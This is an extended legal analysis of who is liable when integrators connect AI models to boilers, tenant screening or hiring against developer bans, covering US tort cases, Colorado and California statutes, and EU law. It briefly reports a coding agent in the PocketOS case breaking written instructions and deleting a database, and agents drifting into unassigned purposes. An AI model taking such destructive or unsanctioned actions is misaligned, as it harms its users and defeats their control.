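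A tenant cannot sue a contractor for breaking the developer's terms, but the tenant's lawyer can show those terms to a jury. A court may treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, whereas a private company's rules are only evidence of what a careful person would have done. That evidence is strongest when a term identifies a hazard and a way to control it, because a contractor who read it knew about both. Herbosch argues that the standard of care should rise with the deployer's knowledge, approaching strict liability when a well-informed expert uses a fairly simple tool.

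The contractor could reply that it followed good engineering practice and that the ban gave no guidance on doing the work safely. A jury might accept this if the contractor had installed an independent temperature limit. A contractor that obeyed the developer's terms could still be liable, since those terms can leave out a sensible precaution.

A deployer without technical knowledge can leave the details to a competent integrator. A building's owner who cannot review code can still ask what stops the water from getting too hot if the software makes a mistake, and can respond when tenants complain. If nobody can supervise a system while it runs, Herbosch would have the court examine the decisions to deploy it and to keep using it.

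Neither firm can escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the exact temperature. California's AB 316 also stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

### Whether a model is a product

Claims against the developer are harder. Product liability law applies only to commercially distributed products, and Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as unsettled whether AI models qualify. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. In lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media, a federal judge in California applied product liability law to some features of the platforms. A California state judge refused to apply it but let the negligence claims continue.

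Whether product liability law applies also depends on how a developer supplies its model. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, but he accepts that a developer who hosts the model and charges for its outputs looks more like a service provider. A developer that gives its weights away does distribute the model, but perhaps not commercially. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability law almost certainly excludes a free release with no commercial motive. If courts extended the law to cover such releases, they might also have to cover a hobbyist who downloads the model and shares an app built on it.

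This classification often has limited effect, because the main test for a defective design resembles negligence, and in many states a claimant can bring negligence and product liability claims together.

### Design defects and foreseeable misuse

Under section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Some courts also or instead ask whether the product is as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California's jury instruction on weighing risks and benefits, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, is more generous to claimants because once they prove that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that its benefits outweigh its risks.

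A maker must also consider some uses it did not intend. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), Chief Judge Cooke gave the example of a screwdriver, whose maker must foresee that people will use it to open cans and must make the shaft strong enough. Connecting a model to a heater is similar, since developers publish instructions for connecting models to tools.

But the claimant still has to identify a better design. A model that never requested high temperatures would be useless for firing pottery, and a model may have no information about what a number controls. A more realistic design would pause the model and display a question about independent limits when a tool's description mentions a boiler. The contractor would probably see that question during testing, but it may also interrupt people who have done everything properly. Ramakrishnan warns that strict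 liability would push developers toward excessive caution, for example by making models refuse ordinary questions about safe doses of medicine.

He also doubts that "design" is always the right word. Training finds a model's weights through automated trial and error, and a victim's real complaint may be that the developer tested the model too little or failed to monitor its use. Negligence law addresses those complaints directly. To help victims prove them, he proposes letting juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. A request for 75 degrees might count as a clear malfunction if the tool's description said that the water went straight to a shower, but it would be much weaker evidence if the tool were called "update_value".

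### Warnings

A product can also be defective because it lacks adequate instructions or warnings. According to Herbosch, the warning must reach the product's users and the people who oversee it, but not necessarily the person it injures. In medicine, for example, a manufacturer may need to warn only the physician. A developer could therefore satisfy its duty by warning the integrator, even if the tenant never hears of the model.

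The victim must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. This is difficult to prove, so courts often presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, a rule that Ramakrishnan calls the "heeding presumption". That presumption is harder to believe if a contractor ignored an outright ban. Still, the contractor might have followed an instruction to install a separate temperature limit, which would have cost little and allowed the project to go ahead.

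### Components and the claim against Google

Under Section 5 of the products Restatement, a company that supplies a component of another product is liable in only two cases. In the first, the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. In the second, the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product's design, the integration made that product defective, and this defect caused the harm.

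The California Supreme Court took a similar approach in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), which concerned valves and pumps on a warship that also contained other companies' asbestos. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product that someone might use with its own. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably even stronger for general-purpose models because their possible uses are so varied.

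*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the component rule on AI, but the case ended without a final ruling on it. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida treated the app as a product for her claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The court also let her pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Yao notes that a related Texas case also named Google as a technology provider.

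Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, according to a news report that Ramakrishnan cites. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a defective component or participated enough to be liable.

The claim against Google depended on a much closer relationship than a developer has with a customer who breaks its terms. Sending an engineer to help design the boiler system would probably count as substantial participation, while publishing a general guide to function calling probably would not. It would be harder to decide if a support employee had fixed an error in the boiler tool's description, and the developer's support records would then be important evidence.

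### Robinson and the hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a moulding machine crushed his hand in October 1971. The machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted it with a safety gate that covered the moulds and electrical switches that kept the machine from running while the gate was open. But Plastic Jewel moulded beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which could not pass through a closed gate. So the company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, which allowed a worker to reach the moulds while the gate was closed and the machine could still run.

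Reed-Prentice knew about this practice because its representatives had visited the factory and seen the same holes in other machines. The plant manager had also asked for a gate that would suit the product. In a letter, Reed-Prentice refused to change the design and complained that its customer had defeated the safety features. The jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and 60% to Plastic Jewel.

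New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed the judgment and dismissed the case. Cooke wrote that a manufacturer must supply a product that is safe at the time of sale, but need not make one that nobody can abuse. If a customer destroys a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". He acknowledged that this rule could leave an injured worker with nobody to sue, because workers' compensation law generally bars claims against the employer.

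Judge Fuchsberg dissented, pointing out that the machine could not make Plastic Jewel's product unless someone cut the hole. The machine cost $28,000. Reed-Prentice could have spent $200 on controls that kept both of the operator's hands busy, or $400 to $500 on a different gate. Fuchsberg would have held the company liable for selling the machine to a customer it knew would misuse it, and for failing to warn the workers.

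*Robinson* would help a developer most if someone had disabled a real safeguard, for instance by retraining a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. It would help less if the integrator had only connected a tool, because function calling exists for that purpose and the model itself would be unchanged. The component rule would then be the better defence.

Later New York cases have limited *Robinson*. In *Lopez v Precision Papers Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division considered a forklift with a removable overhead guard. It contrasted the guard with the gate in *Robinson*, which the employer had permanently ruined and which nobody could claim had been altered to make the machine more versatile or easier to clean. The Court of Appeals agreed that a jury could consider whether the forklift had been reasonably safe. A safety filter that a developer publishes with a model's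 weights and any user can switch off is more like the forklift's guard than the gate in *Robinson*.

A safeguard that does not last may also be defective. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), Judge Abdus-Salaam considered a post-hole digger whose owner had removed its plastic shield after years of use broke it. The owner later lent the machine to a family friend, and it caught the jacket of the friend's 16-year-old stepdaughter, who lost her arm. A replacement shield cost $40. The jury awarded about $8.8 million, so under Hand's formula the shield was worth buying if it reduced the chance of such an injury by more than about one in 220,000.

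Yet the jury assigned Smith only 30% of the responsibility. It assigned 35% to the distributor, 30% to the manufacturer, 3% to the girl's stepfather, who was operating the machine, and 2% to the dealer. The Court of Appeals upheld the result because there was evidence that the shield was badly designed and broke in ordinary use. A developer can expect the same argument if its model's safeguards often fail during normal work and a frustrated integrator turns them off.

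### Liriano and the missing warning

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, the manufacturer still had a duty to warn after a customer removed the safety guard. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant to the United States, had worked at a grocery store for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but it was removed while the store, Super Associated, owned the machine. The grinder had no warning against using it without the guard. When Hobart made the grinder in 1961, it already knew that many customers removed the guards. It began putting warnings on its grinders in 1962.

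The federal appeals court asked New York's Court of Appeals whether a failure-to-warn claim could succeed where *Robinson* would defeat a design claim. In 1998 the state court said it could, reasoning that a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof machine and that a maker may learn after the sale how customers are altering its product. The court added that a maker need not warn about obvious dangers or tell people what they already know.

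In 1999 the federal court upheld the verdict against Hobart. Judge Guido Calabresi explained that a warning can tell people both that something is dangerous and that there is a safer way to use it. Most people know that a meat grinder can injure them, but a new employee may not know that grinders come with guards. The jury had assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store. After a partial retrial about Liriano's own conduct, a jury held him one-third responsible. The dollar amount Hobart owed for its 5% depended on New York's rules for dividing a loss.

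*Liriano* is the greater concern for most developers because they already know that integrators connect models to equipment, and giving a warning takes little effort. Developers who ban "safety-critical control" warn integrators of danger without explaining how to reduce it, but they could do both by instructing integrators to enforce temperature limits outside the model.

Getting that instruction to the right person is harder than putting a sign on a grinder. The developer's terms may reach only the employee who opened the account, and a warning in the model's output may go unread because the harness processes it automatically. The developer could instead put the warning in the programming guide, beside the instructions for creating a tool. It could also argue that a professional heating contractor already knew that scalding water needs a limit.

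### When someone else was also careless

A developer may argue that the integrator's disobedience was a *superseding cause*, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. This defence is weak if the earlier conduct was careless because it risked that later act. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court decision holding that people who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Herbosch likewise doubts that an intervening act will often protect AI developers. He argues that if developers could escape liability by proving a customer's carelessness, they would have an incentive to prepare that defence instead of making their systems safer. But the victim must still prove that the developer itself was careless.

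One kind of carelessness is *negligent entrustment*, which means giving something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it. In the classic English case, *Dixon v. Bell* (1816), the defendant entrusted a loaded gun to a child. Judge Fuchsberg wanted to apply the rule to Reed-Prentice because the company had seen what its customer did with earlier machines.

Courts are more lenient toward ordinary sales to the public. Ramakrishnan quotes a Restatement comment noting that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid licences. In his hypothetical about a university that carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, he would not hold the developer liable unless it had reason to suspect the university would be careless. A claimant would therefore need evidence about the particular customer, such as a support request that described the boiler or an earlier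 suspension for similar conduct.

### What changes when the developer finds out

Reed-Prentice knew what its customer was doing and still won, but a developer that hosts its model should be cautious about relying on that result. Cooke measured the maker's duty at the time the product left its hands. A hosted model never leaves the developer's hands in that sense, because the developer's computers produce each new output. If the developer learns about the boiler on Monday and answers another request on Tuesday, a court could ask whether a reasonable company would have kept answering.

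Downloaded weights are closer to Reed-Prentice's machine, because the developer cannot withdraw them and may be able to do little more than issue a warning.

Section 10 of the products Restatement requires a seller to warn customers after a sale if four conditions are met. The seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk. It can identify people who need the warning and probably do not know of the danger. The warning can reach them in a form they can act on, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. A host with a customer's email address can easily meet these conditions, but a developer often does not know who downloaded its weights.

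If liability depended only on actual knowledge, developers could avoid it by not looking for risks. Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, which is one reason he also wants regulation before harm occurs. A court can reduce this problem by asking what the developer should have known. It could hold a developer responsible for ignoring a clear report about a boiler without expecting the developer to interpret every vague tool description.

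### The controller's maker

The company that made the hot-water controller is also a component supplier, but it has less protection than the developer because its product has one main purpose. Water at 75 degrees is dangerous whether the command came from a language model, a faulty timer or a caretaker's typing error. Because the alleged defect is in the controller itself, the victim does not need to prove that the company helped design the finished system.

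A safer alternative is also easy to describe. An expert in *Hoover* suggested a guard whose removal would stop the digging machine from working. The controller could similarly be designed not to start until the installer had set a maximum temperature.

The maker might reply that it sells only to professional installers, who normally add a separate valve to cool the water before it reaches the taps. A court would then consider how common those valves are and whether the maker told installers in the manual to use one. If the controller had come with a good limit that the contractor disabled, the maker could rely on *Robinson*. Under *Liriano*, the tenant could still argue that the maker should have warned installers not to disable the limit.

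In the scalding case, the contractor is the most clearly negligent party, because it ignored the ban, set no maximum and let the model raise the temperature without confirmation. The owner may also be negligent if it never asked about safeguards. The controller's maker faces a serious claim that its product was defective, unless it reasonably relied on installers to add a limit. The developer can answer most of the product claims, since it took no part in the integration and the contractor knew about the ban. The tenant's best argument against the developer is that the developer banned safety-critical control without explaining how to prevent scalding. That argument would be much stronger if the developer had learned about the boiler and kept providing the model for it.

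### How far developers should answer in tort

Herbosch and Ramakrishnan agree that existing tort law can deal with much of the harm AI causes, but they disagree about how much of it developers should pay for. Herbosch favors something close to strict liability. In a shorter article, *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), he describes the developer as the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent harm most cheaply. The developer controls the training and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. Victims often do not know that an AI system is involved, so making them bear the loss does nothing to prevent future accidents.

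He makes exceptions when the deployer made an informed and voluntary choice, and when the system greatly benefits people who do not pay for it. In the second case, he suggests that society should carry part of the cost through insurance or subsidies.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because general-purpose models produce many benefits that their developers cannot charge for. He imagines a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner later uses those skills to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft. He does not think subsidies solve the problem, because even a heavily subsidised developer would avoid giving a useful but risky answer if that particular answer could lead to a lawsuit.

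The two positions are closer when a customer breaks a clear ban. The contractor made an informed choice, so Herbosch would not hold the developer strictly liable for it. But he also says that people who never chose to deal with an AI system should be able to claim against both developer and deployer, and he does not fully explain how to reconcile these principles. The two positions differ more on a use the developer never considered, such as the pottery kiln. Herbosch's approach would favour holding the developer liable because the hobbyist had no warning, whereas Ramakrishnan would ask whether a reasonable developer would have thought to give one.

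Ramakrishnan has the better argument for general-purpose models. Herbosch considers only AI that performs specific tasks, whose likely harms are easy to list. A tool that looks for tumours, for example, can miss one or report one that is not there. Nobody could write such a short list for a model that can also control a boiler, pay invoices and delete databases. Herbosch is more persuasive about the difficulty of proving a claim, since a tenant knows far less about the model than its developer does. Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction would partly address that difficulty.

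### Whether "any connection is foreseeable" proves too much

Foreseeability alone should not make a developer liable for harm that results when outsiders connect its model to other systems. A claimant can always argue that the connection was foreseeable, because developers advertise tool use and their terms forbid dangerous forms of it. That argument would apply to any boiler, crane or bank account, so the developer of a general-purpose model would in effect be insuring everyone who used it carelessly. By the same reasoning, a company that made electric motors would have to pay for accidents with any machine that contained one.

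Foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care, but the duty requires only reasonable precautions. A developer that knows in general that people will connect its model to equipment can test how the model handles such tools, respond to obvious signs of danger and tell those people to put limits outside the model, but it does not have to find every piece of equipment they connect.

Judges can also decide that no duty exists even though some harm was foreseeable. In a Restatement example that Ramakrishnan quotes, a roadside display distracts drivers, and the judge must first consider whether the law should allow such claims at all, given how ordinary the activity is. A judge could reject a claim that a developer should have investigated every customer before selling access, but allow one based on the developer's failure to respond to an email reporting that its model was overheating a building's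 water.

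## Checking the statutes that deal with unintended uses

A judge deciding a tort claim must decide how much weight to give a developer's ban, its knowledge of the use, and the changes an outsider made. Legislators have settled parts of that question in advance. Colorado has rules on who pays when a business uses an AI system to make discriminatory decisions in a way its developer never intended, and California has limited what defendants can plead. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and a new directive governs compensation for defective products. Each law covers only certain harms and takes effect on its own date, so an investigator should check both points first.

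### Who counts as a developer in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) comes closest to addressing an unsanctioned connection. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The bill replaces an AI law the state passed in 2024, according to the legislature's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

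The act covers *automated decision-making technology*, meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Its main duties apply when that output materially influences a *consequential decision* about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result.

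Suppose a landlord hires a contractor to connect a general-purpose model to its rental applications, although the model's developer forbids any use in housing decisions. The contractor's harness sends the model each applicant's file and gives the landlord a ranking. The model marks down applicants from one ethnic group, and one of them sues for discrimination. The developer's simplest defense is that it is not a "developer" under the act.

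The definition includes companies that sell a covered system, make a component meant for one, or modify a technology so that it becomes covered. It excludes a component's maker if someone else built the component into a covered system without the maker's actual knowledge. The model's developer could rely on this exclusion unless it knew about the ranking project.

Actual knowledge is hard to prove, because it is not enough that the developer should have noticed. The Colorado General Assembly used the phrase "knows or reasonably should know" elsewhere in the act, when defining an important software update, so the narrower wording for components looks deliberate. The narrower wording also gives developers a reason not to look, which is the problem Ramakrishnan raised about tort liability. The act does not define actual knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether a company has it when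 an automated filter has flagged a request to rank tenants but no employee has read the alert.

The definition also excludes an earlier developer if an unaffiliated person modifies its system in a way that changes the system's intended, documented or advertised use. A person who deliberately turns an ordinary technology into a covered one becomes a developer. Under the act, whether a modification is substantial depends on how it changes the system's use, not on how much code it adds. A contractor who adds only a harness and a page of instructions might therefore count as a developer, but the applicant's lawyer could argue that surrounding a model with software does not modify it.

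A separate exclusion covers chat tools that give consumers information, recommendations or other content in everyday language, if they meet two conditions. The tool's use policy must forbid using its content in a consequential decision, and no person may have contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the tool for one. The second condition applies to anyone's conduct, including the contractor's. Once the contractor has configured the model to rank applicants, the finished system probably loses the exclusion, and the contractor and the landlord could not rely on the developer's ban to keep their system outside the act.

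### Colorado's rules on fault and indemnities

If the developer falls within the definition, section 6-1-1707 still limits its liability. In a discrimination claim, the court allocates relative fault between developers and deployers. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer had "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The system must also have materially influenced the decision.

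Any one of the words in that list is enough, because "or" joins them. In Colorado, a developer whose terms forbid tenant screening but whose sales page features a landlord doing it has advertised the use and loses the protection. This addresses part of the sceptic's complaint that developers write broad bans only to avoid paying.

The deployer remains liable for its own acts, including uses the developer did not intend. The landlord in the example chose to use the model for tenant screening, so it could not defend itself by pointing out that the developer had never designed the model for that purpose.

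The act also voids agreements between a developer and a deployer to indemnify either one against liability for its own part in a discriminatory decision. Without this rule, a developer with enough bargaining power could accept its share of fault in court and then make the deployer reimburse it under their contract.

The act makes an exception for a developer whose system someone used in an unintended way, if the developer complied with the act's documentation duties. Those duties require the developer to give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses, its known harmful or inappropriate uses and its limitations, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. But they apply only to systems the developer marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied for consequential decisions. A developer that never offered its model for such decisions could argue that it had no documents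 to provide and therefore complied. If a court accepted that argument, the developer in the rental example could keep its indemnity. It would not owe damages under the section anyway, so the indemnity would mainly help it recover legal costs.

The main limit on these rules is that the provisions on fault, unintended uses and indemnities apply only to claims of unlawful discrimination. They do not cover scalding, a deleted database or a defamatory blog post. The act preserves other liability, expressly including product liability, and complying with it is no defence to a claim under another law. It also gives individuals no new right to sue. An applicant would bring a discrimination claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act's duties on documentation, notice and human review.

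A developer facing a personal-injury claim might still cite the act as evidence that legislators consider it fair to hold deployers responsible for unintended uses. That argument is weak because the legislators chose not to change the rest of the law.

### What California stops defendants from pleading

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant, whether a developer, an integrator or a deployer, may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

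The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no case in which a defendant had succeeded by blaming an AI system. It cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot as an example. The law therefore bars this defence before any Californian court has accepted it.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case and that defendants could still present evidence to rebut it. The final law expressly preserves evidence on all three issues, which answers most of the objection.

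After an unsanctioned connection, a developer can still argue that it could not reasonably have foreseen the use, that a missing safety limit caused the injury, or that the integrator was mostly at fault. The integrator can argue that the developer designed the model badly. Neither can argue that nobody is responsible because the model acted alone. The law also refers to the comparative fault of another "person or entity", so a defendant would struggle to persuade a jury to assign part of the blame to the model.

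Although the law forbids defendants to argue that the model acted by itself, they may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The restriction helps the plaintiff a little, because the plaintiff can answer a claim about foreseeability with evidence, such as test results or earlier incidents showing that models sometimes send dangerous values. But the law does not reduce what the plaintiff has to prove, as one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee.

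### The Federal Trade Commission chairman's remarks

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, takes a similar view of autonomy. According to Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, Ferguson told a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September that he would resist describing AI agents as actors that "break loose" with wills of their own. He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool.

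Ferguson added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records had shown the systems carrying out instructions. That does not describe every case. By Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, the coding agent was working on a task someone had given it, but it broke written instructions that prohibited destructive steps.

According to Hennis, Reuters understood the remarks to be about developers who instruct agents, but the same reasoning applies to a deployer's staff. That reasoning would usually favour the developer when a connection is unsanctioned, since the integrator or deployer writes the instructions. Ferguson took a similar position earlier, in his dissent from the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recalls that he objected to penalizing a developer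 for the possibility that other people would use its multipurpose tool deceptively.

The FTC under Ferguson therefore seems unlikely to pursue a developer merely because a customer misused its model. But Ferguson also suggested that the agency's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. His conference remarks do not bind the FTC, much less a court hearing an injured person's claim.

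### How an outsider becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives its heaviest duties to the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system can be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale.

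Under *Article 25*, in the AI Act Service Desk's official online edition, an outsider becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition is the most relevant to unsanctioned connections because it expressly includes general-purpose systems.

The think tank CERRE gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper that drew on input from Apple, Microsoft and other members. A company licenses a general-purpose system and sends it job descriptions and CVs through an API, and the system returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the system's provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not changed the code or weights. It would then have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, including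 those on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

The first provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. In July 2026 the EU amended Article 25 to specify what this help includes. Where relevant, the first provider must supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing.

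The developer owes no such assistance if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A clear ban therefore helps a developer more under Article 25 than in tort, because it removes a legal duty to assist. An integrator who ignores the ban takes on the provider's obligations without a right to the information it may need to meet them, and so would have good reason to choose another model.

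However, paragraph 4 of the same article has no matching exception. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. A developer would presumably refuse to sign if it had banned the use, and could not sign if it had never heard of it. The text contains no explanation of how the two paragraphs fit together.

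### How clear a prohibition must be

The ban also has to match what the developer tells customers elsewhere. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted those uses.

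A change of purpose makes the outsider a provider only if the system was not already high-risk, so a careless developer could remain the provider. If a developer forbids recruitment in its terms but demonstrates CV ranking in its programming guide, the system may have been high-risk all along. A recruiter who copied the demonstration would then not become the provider merely by using the system for that purpose. Colorado's list of intended, documented and advertised uses leads to much the same result.

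The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments. The European Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Anyone judging a real case should check the final versions of both.

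Those guidelines will need to settle some difficult cases. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates, but people still do the ranking. If this is enough to change the system's purpose, many ordinary customers will become providers of high-risk systems.

Agents raise a harder problem because they may take on a new purpose that nobody chose. An agent with access to a company's files and tools could start doing high-risk work as a step toward some other goal. No person would then have "modified the intended purpose", and CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The agent in the PocketOS deletion also went beyond its assigned task, though that case did not involve a high-risk purpose.

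### Dangerous equipment that is not high-risk

The high-risk category also covers less equipment than its name suggests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. According to its preamble, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation, convenience or efficiency has no safety function, even if it operates inside a regulated product.

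An integrator that designs an AI system to detect overheating and shut down a machine may have built a safety component. One that lets a model run the same machine for convenience, with no safety function, may not have, even though its system could easily be more dangerous. Ordinary product-safety law may still apply to the machine, but Article 25 would not make the second integrator the provider of a high-risk system on the safety-component ground.

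The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to the purposes listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. An integrator who connects a model to a recruitment system in early 2027 will not yet have a high-risk provider's obligations.

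Even after those dates, becoming a provider will not by itself make anyone liable for compensation. The AI Act sets duties for companies and lets authorities enforce them, but an injured person needs another law to claim money.

### Control and consent under the Product Liability Directive

The relevant law will often be the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It entitles people to compensation for harm from defective products without having to prove that anyone was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December in the original text.

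A directive takes effect through the laws of each member state, so an injured person sues under the national statute that implements it. An investigator has to check whether the country concerned has passed such a statute and when it took effect. If a country is late, its older product liability law will generally still govern claims between private parties. Member states may not make the protection stricter or weaker, except where the Directive permits it.

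The Directive's definition of a product includes software, whereas courts in the United States have not settled whether software is a product. A hosted model may instead be a *related service*, which is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The Directive treats a related service as a component, so a developer could not avoid liability simply by arguing that it sells access rather than goods.

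Responsibility for components depends on the *manufacturer's control*. A manufacturer has control over a component if it adds the component itself, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else adding it. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through another company.

The Directive's articles do not define consent, but under its preamble a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand, or failing to prohibit other companies' components. A company that publishes an interface for its heating controller has therefore not consented to every program that uses it. It would have consented to a particular AI model if it had sold the controller with that model and presented the two as one product.

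This protects the company only from responsibility for someone else's defective component. Its own controller can still be defective, and in deciding whether it is, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. A maker that knows customers control its equipment with AI models would find it hard to justify having no upper limit, even if it consented to none of those connections.

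The developer of a model is in a different position because an integrator who builds the model into a finished system is that system's manufacturer, and it is the integrator's control that matters. On the most natural reading of Article 8, the developer of a defective component is liable if the integrator chose to include it and it made the whole system defective. The developer does not have to consent, so a ban does not take the developer outside the Directive.

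The ban matters at a different stage, when a court decides whether the model was defective. The court would consider the model's instructions and presentation, including warnings and prohibited uses, but also its reasonably foreseeable use. The developer also has a defence if it can prove that the defect in the finished system came from the integrator's design. That defence fits a case where the integrator let a model control a heater with no independent limit. It would help less if the model had ignored a clear limit the integrator had given it.

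### Substantial modification

Someone who changes an existing product can also become its manufacturer. This requires a *substantial modification* outside the original manufacturer's control, after which the person supplies the product or puts it into service. Product-safety rules may already define what counts as substantial. If they do not, the change must meet two tests:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
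- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Connecting a chat model to a furnace appears to meet both tests, unless the developer's risk assessment mentioned furnaces. Read literally, the first test could penalize a careful developer, because a company that had listed dangerous heating as a possible misuse of its model would have foreseen the change, while one that had never considered it would not. A court could avoid that result by distinguishing uses the developer planned for from misuses it merely identified, although the articles do not make this distinction.

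An integrator who builds a new system is usually its manufacturer even without the rule on modification, so that rule matters more when someone alters a model and passes it on. A company that retrained a downloaded model to remove its refusals and then sold it would be liable as a manufacturer unless it proved that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. A hobbyist who made the same change for use at home would probably not be liable as a manufacturer, because putting a product into service means using it in the course of a commercial activity.

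The developer of the original model can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. The defence will therefore be harder to use for a company that hosts a model and updates it regularly than for one whose model weights someone else downloaded and altered.

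### Which losses and which software the Directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except damage to the defective product itself or to property used exclusively for professional purposes. It covers lost or corrupted data only if the data were never used for professional purposes.

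It would therefore not cover most of the losses in the AI cases. PocketOS is a company, and its database was professional data. Shambaugh's damaged reputation would not count, although a medically recognised psychological injury might. Heyneman's loss from the unwanted sponsorship in Davos was purely financial. A hobbyist whose AI-controlled kiln burned down the garden shed could claim for the shed if the kiln or the model was defective, but a court could reduce the award if the hobbyist had been careless.

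The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model would normally qualify. A company that releases weights to attract customers might not, because under the Directive a supply can be commercial even if it is free of charge. The company's licence could also disqualify it, since many programmers would not call a model open-source if its licence forbids particular uses, as Meta's does.

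For covered losses, the Directive makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose it, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

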